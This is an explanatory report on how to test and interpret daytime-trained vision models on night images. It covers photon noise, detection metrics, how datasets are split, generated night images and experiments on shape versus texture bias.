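# Testing daytime-trained vision models on night images: what the results say about shape, texture and colour

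## What darkness does to an image, and what a night test is meant to show

A day-to-night test measures how well a computer vision model trained on daytime images recognises objects in images taken at night. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose internal weights have been fitted to thousands or millions of labelled images. Engineers run these tests because cars, surveillance systems and wildlife cameras work around the clock, but labelled night images are scarce. The tests can also help show what a model relies on to recognise objects. A parked car has the same shape at midnight as at noon, but its paint and the grain of the road beneath it look different, so a model that still finds the car at night seems to have found it by its shape. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what darkness does to an image and what the scores measure.

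### Shape, texture and colour

A cue is any property of an image that a model can use to recognise an object. This report considers three cues, which are shape, texture and colour. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines an object's shape as the set of contours that describe its three-dimensional form. These include contours inside the silhouette, such as the edge of a car door. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) divides shape into global shape, the outline of the whole object, and local shape, the form of its parts. A model that recognises cars by their wheels relies on local shape and might not need the outline.

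Texture is the fine, often repeating detail of a surface such as fur, brick or woven cloth. It consists mostly of small changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so that one patch looks much like the next. By this definition a photograph filled with bottles is a texture, even though each bottle has a shape, so the line between texture and shape is blurred. Colour means chromatic information apart from layout and brightness, roughly what a photograph loses when converted to greyscale.

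Burgert and colleagues also distinguish a model's preference for a cue from its reliance on it. Preference is which cue decides the answer when two cues point to different classes, as in the cue-conflict images by Geirhos and colleagues, one of which shows a cat with an elephant's skin. Reliance is how much accuracy the model loses when a cue is removed. A model can prefer texture in a conflict because the texture is conspicuous, yet still classify images accurately without it. Night images degrade some cues more than others but contain no engineered conflict, so a night test is evidence about reliance, if it is evidence about either.

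### What a detector outputs and how researchers score it

The simplest vision model is a classifier, which gives each image one label. Its accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly. Most night studies on roads instead use object detectors, which output rectangular boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. A human annotator supplies the true boxes. To decide whether a predicted box counts as correct, the scoring program calculates intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two identical boxes score 1. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 0.5, the usual threshold for a match.

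Every detection is then either a match or a false alarm, and every true object without a match is a miss. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of true objects that the detector found, and the miss rate is the share it missed. *ShadowWolf* (2025), a study of automatic labelling for wildlife cameras, reports results for a YOLO detector, one of a widely used family of fast detectors. On 806 daytime images, the detector found 560 wolves, missed 538 and raised 72 false alarms. Its precision was 560/632, or 89%, its recall 560/1,098, or 51%, and its miss rate 49%.

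These figures hold at one confidence threshold. Lowering it makes the detector report more boxes, which raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of that area over all classes (*A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models*, 2021). The score also depends on the overlap threshold. AP50 counts any box with at least 50% overlap, while a stricter version averages the score over thresholds from 50% to 95% in steps of five points (*Cognitive-YOLO*, 2025). The choice can change the apparent size of a night-time deficit. *2PCNet* (Kennerley, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested two detectors on night images from the driving dataset BDD100K, one trained on daytime road images and the other on night-time road images. The day-trained detector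 was 5.1 points behind on the paper's main score and 1.8 points behind on the stricter average.

Pedestrian studies tend to use the miss rate, where higher is worse, because missing a pedestrian is the more serious error. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) reports that eight pedestrian detectors missed on average about 17% of both men and women by day, and 33% of men and 37% of women at night. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) details a common refinement, the log-average miss rate. This is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine false-alarm levels, from one per hundred images to one per image, each set by adjusting the detector's confidence threshold. Fixing the false-alarm levels prevents a detector from lowering its miss rate simply by putting boxes everywhere.

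### How an image forms at night

In a digital camera, photons strike a pixel and free electrons in proportion to the light's intensity, and the electronics convert those electrons into a voltage and then a number. Photons arrive at random, so two exposures of the same unchanging surface give slightly different counts. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) describes this variation, called shot noise, with the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events. Shot noise comes from the light itself, so even a perfect sensor could not avoid it, according to *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020). Real sensors also add read noise from their own electronics. Read noise does not shrink when the scene darkens, so it is larger relative to the signal at night.

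A camera can brighten a picture of a dark scene by raising its gain, the factor by which it multiplies the signal. Raising the gain also multiplies the shot noise and magnifies small errors in the sensor. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) examines one such error, in the black level, the reading that the camera treats as complete darkness. At the amplification typical of low-light processing, 100 to 200 times, a tiny error in the black level becomes a visible tint, often purplish, in the darkest parts of the picture. A night photograph can therefore contain colours that no object or lamp in the scene has.

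The camera can also keep the shutter open longer, which collects more photons but causes blur whenever something moves. An object that crosses the frame at 300 pixels per second smears over 0.3 pixels in an exposure of a thousandth of a second, and over 10 pixels in a thirtieth. Surface detail finer than the smear averages away, and contours at right angles to the movement become gradual transitions, while contours parallel to it stay sharp. Kennerley and colleagues point out that a camera may also fail to focus in the dark because it finds no reference points.

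Artificial lamps change more than brightness. Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, start from a standard model of reflection in which the light that reaches the camera from a point x at wavelength λ is

E(λ, x) = e(λ, x) · [(1 − ρ(x))² · R(λ, x) + ρ(x)]

Here e is the light that falls on the point, R is the reflectivity of the material, and ρ is the share of light that bounces straight off a shiny surface without taking on the material's colour. R is the same by day and by night, but nightfall changes the strength, colour and direction of e, and so changes what the camera receives. Under a street lamp that emits a narrow band of orange light, a red car and a blue car differ in brightness but hardly in hue, because the lamp supplies almost no blue for the blue paint to reflect. A small lamp close to an object also casts harder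 shadows than an overcast sky, and wet or polished surfaces reflect a bright image of the lamp, which the ρ term describes.

Night scenes also contain a wider range of brightness than a camera can record, because headlights and street lamps are far brighter than anything near them. An exposure that suits the lamps leaves the pavement black, while one that suits the pavement turns each lamp into a white patch with a glow around it. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) describes the night images in BDD100K as much darker than the day images, with harsh lights and low dynamic range, but still in colour. The glow affects small objects most, and Kennerley and colleagues report that glare or noise easily overwhelms them.

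Many wildlife and security cameras light night scenes with an infrared flash or lamp that animals and people barely notice. In that mode the camera records a single channel of brightness and no colour. *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020) reports a system that uses this difference to sort trail-camera images into day and night by hue, which is close to zero at night. Materials also reflect infrared differently from visible light, so two patches of fur that contrast by day may match at night. The term "night image" therefore covers both street images, which have distorted colour and strong noise, and infrared trail-camera images, which have no colour and may be fairly clean at short range.

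### A worked example of photon noise

Shot noise follows a Poisson distribution, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, the count typically varies by the square root of N. Suppose a surface pattern makes some pixels 5% brighter than their neighbours, and the object's contour separates two regions that differ in brightness by 50%. The table compares both differences with the noise in a single pixel.

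| Photons per pixel | Noise | 5% texture contrast | 50% contour contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 500 photons, 5 noise units | 5,000 photons, 50 noise units |
| 100 | 10 | 5 photons, 0.5 noise units | 50 photons, 5 noise units |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.5 photons, 0.16 noise units | 5 photons, 1.6 noise units |

With N photons, a contrast c is c√N times the noise. At 10,000 photons the texture is easy to see. At 100 photons it is weaker than the noise, but the contour is as clear as the texture was at 10,000. At 10 photons the contour is also close to disappearing. Raising the gain does not change these ratios.

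Texture fades first here because the example gives it the weaker contrast. Most surface detail is fainter than most object outlines, though a zebra's stripes will stay visible longer than the outline of a dark coat against a dark wall. The example also treats each pixel separately, whereas a model can average along a contour, which runs through many pixels. Averaging over 10 pixels raises the contour's contrast from 1.6 to 5 noise units. Fine texture gains little from averaging over neighbouring pixels, since that also cancels the bright and dark spots that make up the pattern. Lengyel and colleagues found this trade-off when they built edge filters of adjustable width. Narrow filters kept detail but let noise through, while wide ones resisted noise but could lose important detail.

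A simulation supports the order of events. In *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference*, Ma, Laydevant and colleagues (2026) added shot noise to 784-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing to simulate progressively fewer photons. With a million photons per picture, nothing visible was missing. At 1,000 photons, little more than one per pixel, fine details had gone but the overall shape was still discernible. At 100, a pullover could be mistaken for a shirt or a coat, and at 10 only scattered dots remained. Garments with similar silhouettes became indistinguishable sooner than trousers or bags did. Averaging over many pixels can therefore recover shape even at about one photon per pixel, well below the last row of the table. The simulation included only shot noise, so a real camera would do worse at the same light level.

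Street scenes at night are seldom this dark throughout. Ma and colleagues estimate that ordinary bright images have thousands of photons per pixel, and a single night image can include most of the light levels in the table, from a well-lit shop front to an unlit verge. Some objects in it keep their texture, others keep only their contours, and a few keep neither.

### The inference and its premises

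The argument from night accuracy to shape has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The geometry of the objects is the same at night as by day.
2. Their texture and colour are different.
3. The model's training contained no night images, so the model cannot have learned what these objects look like at night.
4. Therefore the accuracy that the model keeps at night measures its reliance on shape.

A car keeps its shape at dusk, but the contours in its image change. Some disappear, as when a dark roof meets a dark sky or motion blurs an edge. New ones appear along shadows and at the border of a headlight beam, and a model that relies on contours will respond to these too. If enough real contours are missing, even a model that used only shape would fail, and its failure would look exactly like reliance on texture. The test would then understate how much the model uses shape.

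Darkness alters texture and colour but doesn't necessarily remove them. Under a bright street lamp there may be enough light to preserve surface detail, and a red traffic light is still red. If we assume these cues are gone, we will wrongly count accuracy that depends on them as evidence for shape. In laboratory studies, researchers can measure how much of a cue they have removed. Burgert and colleagues found, for example, that an edge-preserving smoothing filter left about 52% of the original texture and 80% of the shape information on their scales. Night photographs come with no such measurement, and the proportions vary across the image.

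Night images also contain cues that don't fit under shape, texture or colour. The clearest example is a car's lit tail lights, a pair of red spots at a certain height above the road that identify the car very reliably even when its body is invisible. A day-trained detector could have learned this cue, because drivers also brake by day. Detecting a car this way is weak evidence of recognition by shape, since the detector could have found the car without seeing its outline. The surroundings are another cue. A faint blob on the carriageway is probably a vehicle whatever its shape, and the layout of a street, like the shape of the cars in it, doesn't change at night.

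Models described as daytime-trained have often not been trained only on daytime images. Most researchers start with a network already trained on a large general collection, then continue training it on their own daytime images. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) compares several night-time methods with a "daytime-only baseline", one version of which is a YOLO model pretrained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that isn't restricted to daylight. Only the later, task-specific training was daytime-only. Training can also include daytime images altered to look darker. Many researchers randomly alter training images to make the model more robust, and changes to brightness and contrast are among the most common alterations. Lengyel and colleagues used both, along with changes to hue and saturation, in their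 main day-to-night experiment on photographs. A model trained this way may stay accurate at night because it learned to tolerate faint texture and odd colour, without using shape any more than before.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if nothing except the change in cues lowers the score. In laboratory tests by Geirhos and colleagues, networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, which keep the contours and discard the texture. They warned that the loss of texture was not the only possible explanation, because networks of this kind perform poorly after any large change in image statistics, whichever cue it affects. They therefore turned to cue-conflict images, whose statistics are closer to those of natural photographs. A night image differs from the training data in brightness, contrast, noise and blur all at once, so the warning applies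 to it at least as strongly.

### Four causes of a loss

A day-trained model can score lower at night for four reasons, and only one of them, cue reliance, bears on whether the model uses shape. In that case, the model relied on texture or colour, the night changed them, and the contours still in the picture did not make up for the change.

Another source is information missing from the image. If the sensor did not record an object, no model can find it there. Ma and colleagues explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory under which no later computation can restore what the measurement has lost. But a dark picture can hold more information than it appears to. In *Seeing into Darkness*, Chen and Perona (2016) designed a classifier that works directly on streams of photon counts, and they report performance comparable to that of conventional systems with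 less than a thousandth of the usual light. A practical check is to train the same kind of model on night images and measure how well it does. In the study by Kennerley and colleagues, the day-trained detector reached an average precision of 41.1 on night images and the night-trained detector reached 46.2. Both used the same test images, so missing information cannot explain the five-point difference. The images also contain enough information for a score above 46.2, because the study's proposed method, which adapts a day-trained detector using unlabelled night images, reached 46.4.

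Accuracy can also fall because darkness shifts the network's activation statistics. Each layer of a network outputs a set of numbers, called activations, and the next layer is fitted to the range those numbers had during training. A darker image changes that range. Lengyel and colleagues averaged a standard network's activations over a set of normally lit images and a darker set showing the same kinds of objects, and found a clear shift in every layer they examined. The objects were computer renderings, which rules out changes in content and most camera effects. If every pixel darkens by the same factor, the ratios between pixels don't change, so contours, texture and colour keep their relative strength. Ma and colleagues compare this to putting on sunglasses. Such dimming removes no cue, so a network's failure under it doesn't show whether the network uses shape or texture. In real photographs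 all four sources of loss occur together, but Lengyel and colleagues have some evidence that shifted activations contribute. They used each batch of test images to recompute the averages with which the network rescales its activations, and accuracy on night photographs rose significantly without retraining.

The remaining source is different content, since day and night photographs usually show different places and different mixtures of objects, and difficulty varies a great deal with both. One published pedestrian detector listed by Feifel and colleagues has a log-average miss rate of 11% on pedestrians who are mostly in view and 49% on those who are heavily hidden. A night collection with more crowded pavements could therefore produce a large loss even if darkness had no effect. Content can also make night images easier. In *ShadowWolf*, scores generally improved on the night images, which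 the researchers had not expected. They attribute the weaker daytime result to distant wolves that human annotators could pick out but the detector could not. The designers of the trail-camera system that sorts images by hue trained one network for day images and another for night images. The night network was more accurate, at 98% against 94%, which they attribute to night backgrounds that look much the same from one site to the next.

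## How day-to-night tests are built and scored

A night-time score depends partly on where the night images came from. Researchers obtain them in five ways: splitting one dataset by time of day, combining separate datasets, photographing the same route twice, rendering scenes in a simulator, or converting day images with a generative model. Each method changes more than the light, so a drop in the score may not be due to darkness alone.

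### Dividing one dataset by time of day

Many road studies use BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 forty-second video clips from tens of thousands of drivers. Annotators drew boxes around ten classes of objects in one frame from each clip, and each frame has tags for time of day, weather and scene type. In *Day to Night Image Style Transfer with Light Control*, Čech (2021) compared five driving datasets with enough labelled night images for his purposes. BDD100K had the largest share of night images, about 40%, while two other large datasets, nuScenes and Waymo, had less than 12%.

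*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) tabulates the public labels, and the counts below are totals from its tables. The labels of the official test images are not public, so researchers usually test on the validation images.

| Time-of-day tag | Training | Validation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 36,728 | 5,258 | 41,986 |
| Night | 27,971 | 3,929 | 31,900 |
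| Dawn or dusk | 5,027 | 778 | 5,805 |
| Undefined | 137 | 35 | 172 |

Dividing the dataset by tag keeps the collection method, image size, class list and annotation rules the same, but the scenes still differ. In the validation images of city streets, annotators marked 2.9 people per image by day and 1.1 at night, and 12.0 vehicles by day and 9.9 at night. Residential streets make up 16% of the day images and 7% of the night images. Vehicle sizes hardly differ. In the images as Becker and colleagues fed them to their detector, 71% of city vehicles were less than 32 pixels tall by day and 70% at night.

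Weather is harder to compare. About 32% of day images are tagged "overcast" or "partly cloudy", but fewer than 1% of night images are. Annotators probably couldn't see the clouds at night and chose "clear". A study that keeps only "clear" day and night images therefore compares cloudless days with nights of unknown cloud cover.

The time-of-day tags also contain errors. Čech checked every image and found 951 wrong tags, about 1.2% of the total, including 237 night images and 214 dawn or dusk images tagged as daytime. He then trained detectors using the original and the corrected tags, with five runs each, and tested them on night images. After the correction, the day-trained detector's mean AP50 fell from 47.3 to 44.5, while the night-trained detector's rose from 52.7 to 53.0. The correction changed the test images too, but the night-trained score hardly moved, so most of the fall probably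 came from removing night and twilight images from the daytime training set. The gap between the two detectors grew from 5.4 points to 8.5, so the original tags had understated it by about a third.

### Combined datasets, repeated routes and simulators

Combining datasets gets around the shortage of night images, but factors other than lighting also vary unless researchers deliberately match them. The NightOwls dataset contains only night images, so the day images for a comparison have to come from another collection with different cameras, streets and annotators. In the Diverse Weather benchmark, according to *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025), the sunny-day and clear-night images come from BDD100K, the rainy-night images are renderings based on BDD100K, and the foggy-day images come from two other datasets. Only the comparison between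 sunny days and clear nights avoids both a change of source and a rendering step.

Driving the same route by day and by night keeps the buildings and road layout the same and the viewpoint roughly the same. The Alderley dataset does this over 8 km of an Australian suburb, and its makers aligned the day and night frames by hand. The Oxford RobotCar dataset has more than 100 drives along one 10 km route, 6% of them at night. Neither includes boxes around objects, as Čech points out, so neither can be used to score a detector without further annotation. The cars and pedestrians that a detector has to find are also the parts of a street most likely to have moved between drives. Wildlife cameras at fixed sites have the same limitation, because the animals move between images. Aligned pairs like those in the DarkDriving dataset come closer to a controlled comparison.

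In a simulator, a programmer can change only the light and leave every object in place, but simulated day and night images aren't necessarily paired this way. Kennerley and colleagues used labels to select clear-weather day and night images from SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset. This rules out rain and fog as explanations for differences in results, but it doesn't match each day scene with the same scene at night. Simulated night images also lack any sensor noise, glare or focus error that the programmers did not model.

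### Generated night images

A generative model can turn a labelled day image into a night image with the same objects in the same positions, so the original bounding boxes still apply. CycleGAN, a widely used method, learns to do this from separate collections of day and night images, without matched pairs. One network, G, turns day images into night images, and another, F, does the reverse. Two further networks learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, and training adjusts G and F to make that harder. Training also penalises the difference between a day image x and F(G(x)), the result of translating it to night and back, which makes G less likely to alter the scene.

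This keeps the layout largely intact but does not guarantee realistic light. Čech found unnatural green and red lamps in some generated images and a sparkling sky in another. A detector trained on CycleGAN's night images reached a mean AP50 of 39.1 on real night images, below the 44.5 of one trained on the unaltered day images. A generated image also starts from a fully lit photograph, so it can show contours that a camera would not have recorded in the dark.

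*Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, published in October 2026, examines whether generated images can make up for a shortage of night images in a test set. The researchers built two test sets with too few night images. One had 864 day and 100 night images from Caltech Camera Traps, a wildlife collection, and the task was to decide whether an animal was present. The other had 1,000 day and 100 night images from BDD100K, and the task was object detection.

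A model that matches images to text descriptions sorted each dataset into day and night images, with precision and recall of 95% on the wildlife images and 98% on the road images. For each dataset, the researchers trained a copy of a newer version of CycleGAN on real day and night images and used it to convert the day images to night. Finally, they compared a neural network's internal representations of the images and found that the generated night images were closer to real night images than the original day images were.

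To see whether the generated images gave trustworthy scores, the researchers trained two models for each task, one on day images and one on the same day images plus real night images. For the wildlife models, they counted 10:00 to 18:00 as day and 23:00 to 04:00 as night. They scored these models with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and score | Training images | Real day | Generated night | Real night |
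|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, F1 | Day | 0.711 | 0.100 | 0.073 |
| Wildlife, F1 | Day and night | 0.694 | 0.452 | 0.445 |
| BDD100K, mean AP50 | Day | 0.526 | 0.372 | 0.354 |
| BDD100K, mean AP50 | Day and night | 0.517 | 0.411 | 0.411 |

The generated images produced nearly the same scores as real night images and led to the right choice of model. On the original BDD100K test set, which was mostly daytime, the day-trained detector was slightly ahead, at 0.467 to 0.462. It fell behind when the researchers added either generated night images (0.403 to 0.417) or real ones (0.427 to 0.443).

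These results support using generated images to choose between a model that has seen night images and one that hasn't, but they don't establish that the images are a good test of shape. The researchers also swapped the two generators, so that the one trained on wildlife images, where most night photographs are infrared, altered the road images. The altered images looked very different from real street scenes at night, yet the scores barely changed, at 0.366 for the day-trained detector and 0.409 for the other. The swap did affect scores on the wildlife images, where the day-trained model scored 0.282, compared with 0.073 on real night images.

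Both detectors lost more than 10 points on generated night versions of the same road scenes, so different content can't explain the loss. The generator might explain some of it, because the researchers suspect that its limited resolution blurs fine detail. That blurring would reduce the accuracy of a detector that relied on texture, regardless of darkness.

### Whether the training images were all taken by day

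The COCO photographs used to pretrain many day-trained detectors include some taken after dark, but none of the studies above reports how many. In *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026) help to show whether this matters by training some detectors both with and without COCO pretraining. They selected 27,971 day images and as many night images from BDD100K, and used 90% of each set for training.

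Without pretraining, a large YOLO detector reached a mean AP50 of 49.3 on night images after daytime training and 53.3 after night-time training. With COCO pretraining, the scores were 50.4 and 54.8. Pretraining raised both scores but did not narrow the gap between them, so for this detector the night photographs in COCO don't seem to have made up for the missing night training. Pretraining would probably matter more with a smaller set of day images.

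Dawn and dusk images cause a similar problem because they already contain headlights, street lamps and dark surfaces. Čech trained one detector on 26,000 day images and another on 30,000 day, dawn and dusk images. On night images, the first scored 44.5 and the second 48.1. The larger training set may account for some of the improvement, but the twilight images probably account for more.

Counting twilight images as night would make the night-time loss look smaller, because most of them are nearly as easy as day images for a day-trained detector. The COCO-pretrained detector that Pavlitska and colleagues trained on day images scored 60.5 by day, 58.9 at dawn and dusk, and 50.4 at night. The twilight figure is approximate at best, since they report 3,939 dawn and dusk test images and the official validation set has only 778. The safest approach is to leave twilight out of both training and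 testing, as the clock-time cutoffs for the wildlife models did.

### Splitting the raw drop

Suppose a detector trained on day images scores 60 by day and 50 at night. Its raw drop is 10 points, but that figure doesn't distinguish between night images that are hard for any detector and daytime training that prepares a detector badly for the night. A night-trained reference makes the distinction possible. This is the same detector trained on an equal number of night images. If S(day, night) is the score of a detector trained on day images and tested on night images, then

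S(day, day) − S(day, night) = [S(day, day) − S(night, night)] + [S(night, night) − S(day, night)]

or, in words,

raw drop = difficulty gap + transfer gap

If the reference scores 55 at night, the difficulty gap is 60 − 55 = 5 and the transfer gap is 55 − 50 = 5. If it scores only 51, the same raw drop consists of 9 points of difficulty and 1 of transfer. If it scores 62, the night images are easier for a detector trained on them than the day images are for a day-trained one. The difficulty gap is then −2 and the transfer gap is 12. (All these scores are invented.)

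*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) defines the same three quantities for language models and finds that a large raw drop often comes mainly from a difference in difficulty between the domains. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a set of ten benchmarks whose test data differ from their training data, illustrates the problem with the example of wheat detection. A detector trained on European fields might do badly on North American ones because the wheat there grows more densely. A detector trained on North American fields would have the same trouble, so the raw drop would exaggerate the harm done by training in Europe.

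Night images can also be easier for some tasks. Koh and colleagues trained a network on BDD100K images from all times of day to report which of nine kinds of object were present. It was correct 87.1% of the time on a mixture of images and 89.7% on images taken outside daytime. They suggest that noticing tail lights is easier than drawing an accurate box around a car in the dark. Night scenes also contain fewer people, so "no pedestrian" is the right answer more often.

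Only the transfer gap is evidence of what the day-trained detector has learned. It compares that detector with a night-trained one on the same night images, so the objects and missing information are the same and only the training differs. The difficulty gap compares two detectors that are each tested on the kind of image they were trained on, and it can be large whatever cues they use.

Even the transfer gap reflects more than reliance on texture and colour. Shifted activation statistics contribute to it, as does anything a model can learn only from night images, such as what headlight glare looks like. The night-trained reference model has also learned from the mix of streets and traffic typical of night images, which can help it on a test set with the same mix.

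The size of the gap also depends on the choice of reference. When Pavlitska and colleagues trained their detector without pretraining on day and night images together, it scored 56.1 at night. Using that model as the reference would raise the transfer gap from 4.1 points to 6.8, but the model had twice as many training images. Koh and colleagues had too few test-type images in any WILDS benchmark to train a reference on a set of equal size, so where they could they trained it on a mixture of both kinds of image. They warn that a mixture can also make the reference too weak, because the model has to fit both kinds at once.

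### Controls that separate the causes

Comparison with a model trained on night images accounts for information missing from those images and for differences in content between the test sets. It does not separate the effects of relying on texture and colour from those of shifted activations, so further controls are needed.

Some published tests match objects by size and class. Becker and colleagues took a YOLO detector trained on COCO and recorded how its recall, precision and false alarms on vehicles changed with the confidence threshold. They then calculated a distance between the curves for different conditions. Clear, rainy and snowy nights were 1.8 to 2.4 units from clear daytime. Overcast, rainy and snowy days were at most 0.5 units away, close to the 0.44 that separated two samples of the same condition. The difference between day and night was similar for small, medium and large vehicles,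 so object size can't explain it. The type of scene also had a considerable effect. City streets and highways were 1.14 units apart in daytime alone, so a careful test should match scene type too. Matching classes is simpler because average precision is calculated separately for each class, so researchers can report cars and pedestrians separately.

The BDD100K and wildlife tests described above do not report the remaining controls: greyscale, dimmed and noisy day images, and human observers. These controls are proposals based on how night images form, and established practice gives little indication of how well they would work.

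Testers can estimate how much a day-trained model relies on colour by measuring how much accuracy it loses on greyscale copies of day images. The loss from colour could be larger at night, because misleading colours under a street lamp may reduce accuracy more than missing colour does.

If the calculation has enough numerical precision, dimming a day image by the same factor at every pixel removes no cues, so any loss of accuracy comes from shifted activations. But an ordinary image file stores only 256 brightness levels per channel. Dimming the image sixteenfold and saving it again leaves about 16 levels, which erases faint texture.

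Adding noise to the dimmed image simulates the shortage of light. For a chosen light level, a program converts each pixel's brightness to an expected number of photons, draws a random count from a Poisson distribution with that mean, and converts the count back to brightness. Comparing a model's accuracy on the noisy and noise-free dimmed images isolates the effect of noise. Accuracy may fall because noise hides texture that the model relied on or because it removes the object from the image altogether. Training the same model on noisy images can help to distinguish these causes, since accuracy will recover only if the images still contain the information needed to identify the object.

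Human observers provide another check on missing information. If people can identify cars that a detector misses in the same night images, the sensor recorded enough to recognise them. However, human accuracy is not a fair comparison for a day-trained model, because people have seen many nights. Čech gave three volunteers a different task, asking them whether his generated images looked realistic.

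In ordinary night tests, annotators can't draw boxes around objects they can't see. The labels therefore omit objects lost in the dark, and the score understates how much information is missing. Copying the boxes from an aligned day image avoids this if the objects haven't moved, but the test then counts a miss for every object that nobody could have found in the night image.

Even with all these controls, a model could score similarly on two sets of images for different reasons. In a separate experiment, Becker and colleagues applied 17 artificial degradations, including noise, blur and pixelation, to everyday photographs. Different kinds of degradation sometimes changed the detector's behaviour in nearly the same way, and knowing that two degradations were of the same kind was only slightly better than chance at predicting a similar response. If a dimmed, noisy day image produces the same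 score as a real night image, researchers still need to check whether the model misses the same kinds of object in both.

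## Laboratory tests of shape, texture and colour

In a laboratory, researchers can change an object's texture or colour without changing the lighting. Their experiments suggest how much accuracy a day-trained model should lose at night because of each cue, although the results conflict on how heavily standard networks depend on texture.

### Cue-conflict images

Geirhos and colleagues popularised the claim that neural networks recognise objects mainly by texture. They tested convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, that had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier experiments had shown that networks could still classify images with a scrambled layout. This suggested that texture might be enough, although a common view was that such networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

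To test this, they used style transfer to make cue-conflict images, such as the cat with an elephant's skin. Style transfer adjusts an image step by step until its layout matches one picture and its surface statistics match another. The source pictures were 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 everyday classes such as cats, cars and bottles. All four networks in the study classified every source picture correctly. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class, 1,280 in all, and excluded the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same class from the analysis.

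A model can answer with the shape's class, the texture's class or some other class. Shape bias ignores the other answers:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a model sees 100 conflict images and gives 18 shape answers, 42 texture answers and 40 others. Its shape bias is 18/60, or 30%. A second model gives 6 shape answers, 4 texture answers and 90 others. Its shape bias is 6/10, or 60%, yet it names the right shape a third as often as the first model. A high shape bias therefore doesn't mean a model is good at recognising shapes.

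Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. Both people and networks gave many answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shape and name the texture.

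### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The ordinary network's low shape bias therefore came from its training images, not its design.

A further test showed that the repainting had removed useful local detail. A network restricted to patches nine pixels wide had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 10% of the repainted ones.

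They tested whether this training helps detection by building each network into Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, and running it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of everyday photographs.

| Images used to train the network | ImageNet accuracy | PASCAL VOC mean AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7 | 75.1 |

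The best detector gained 4.4 points, from 70.7 to 75.1. The researchers see this as a benefit of shape, since the true boxes follow the outlines of objects. But the network with the 81% shape bias, which had trained on stylised images alone, gained nothing. The improvement came only with a mixture of stylised and ordinary images. That mixture was twice as large as either set, so greater variety in the training images could also explain the improvement.

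### Three objections to the conflict design

In September 2025, Burgert and colleagues argued that the conflict images exaggerate the difference between people and networks. Their first objection is that the textures also include colour and local shape. For example, an image with the shape of a boat and the "texture" of a chair contains the chair's colours and recognisable pieces of its outline, so a network that answers "chair" may have used those pieces.

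They also object that style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object. A convolutional network pools evidence from every part of the image, so it receives far more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives this objection some support. When they filled an object's silhouette with a texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was less pronounced, though the researchers considered these images harder to interpret.

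The last objection is that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, so someone unsure how to answer might have picked the icon that resembled the outline on the screen. This could have raised the human score, but it can't explain why the networks chose textures.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue from an image and measured how much accuracy remained. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. The filter smooths fur or brick but largely preserves strong edges. They removed colour by converting the image to greyscale, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into square tiles and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the outline but leaves many parts intact, while a six-by-six grid cuts up the parts too.

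The texture and shape filters were checked on 800 ImageNet pictures. The texture score averages two measures: the variation in brightness within small windows and the share of the image's energy in fine detail. The shape score compares the image before and after filtering, averaging the similarity of the edges and the correlation between the brightness gradients. A score of 1 means the filter removed nothing.

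| Filter | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Tile shuffling, six by six | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The bilateral filter gave the best compromise, but the comparison was uneven because shuffling removed 82% of the measured shape, while the filter removed only 48% of the measured texture. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because it is the harsher treatment.

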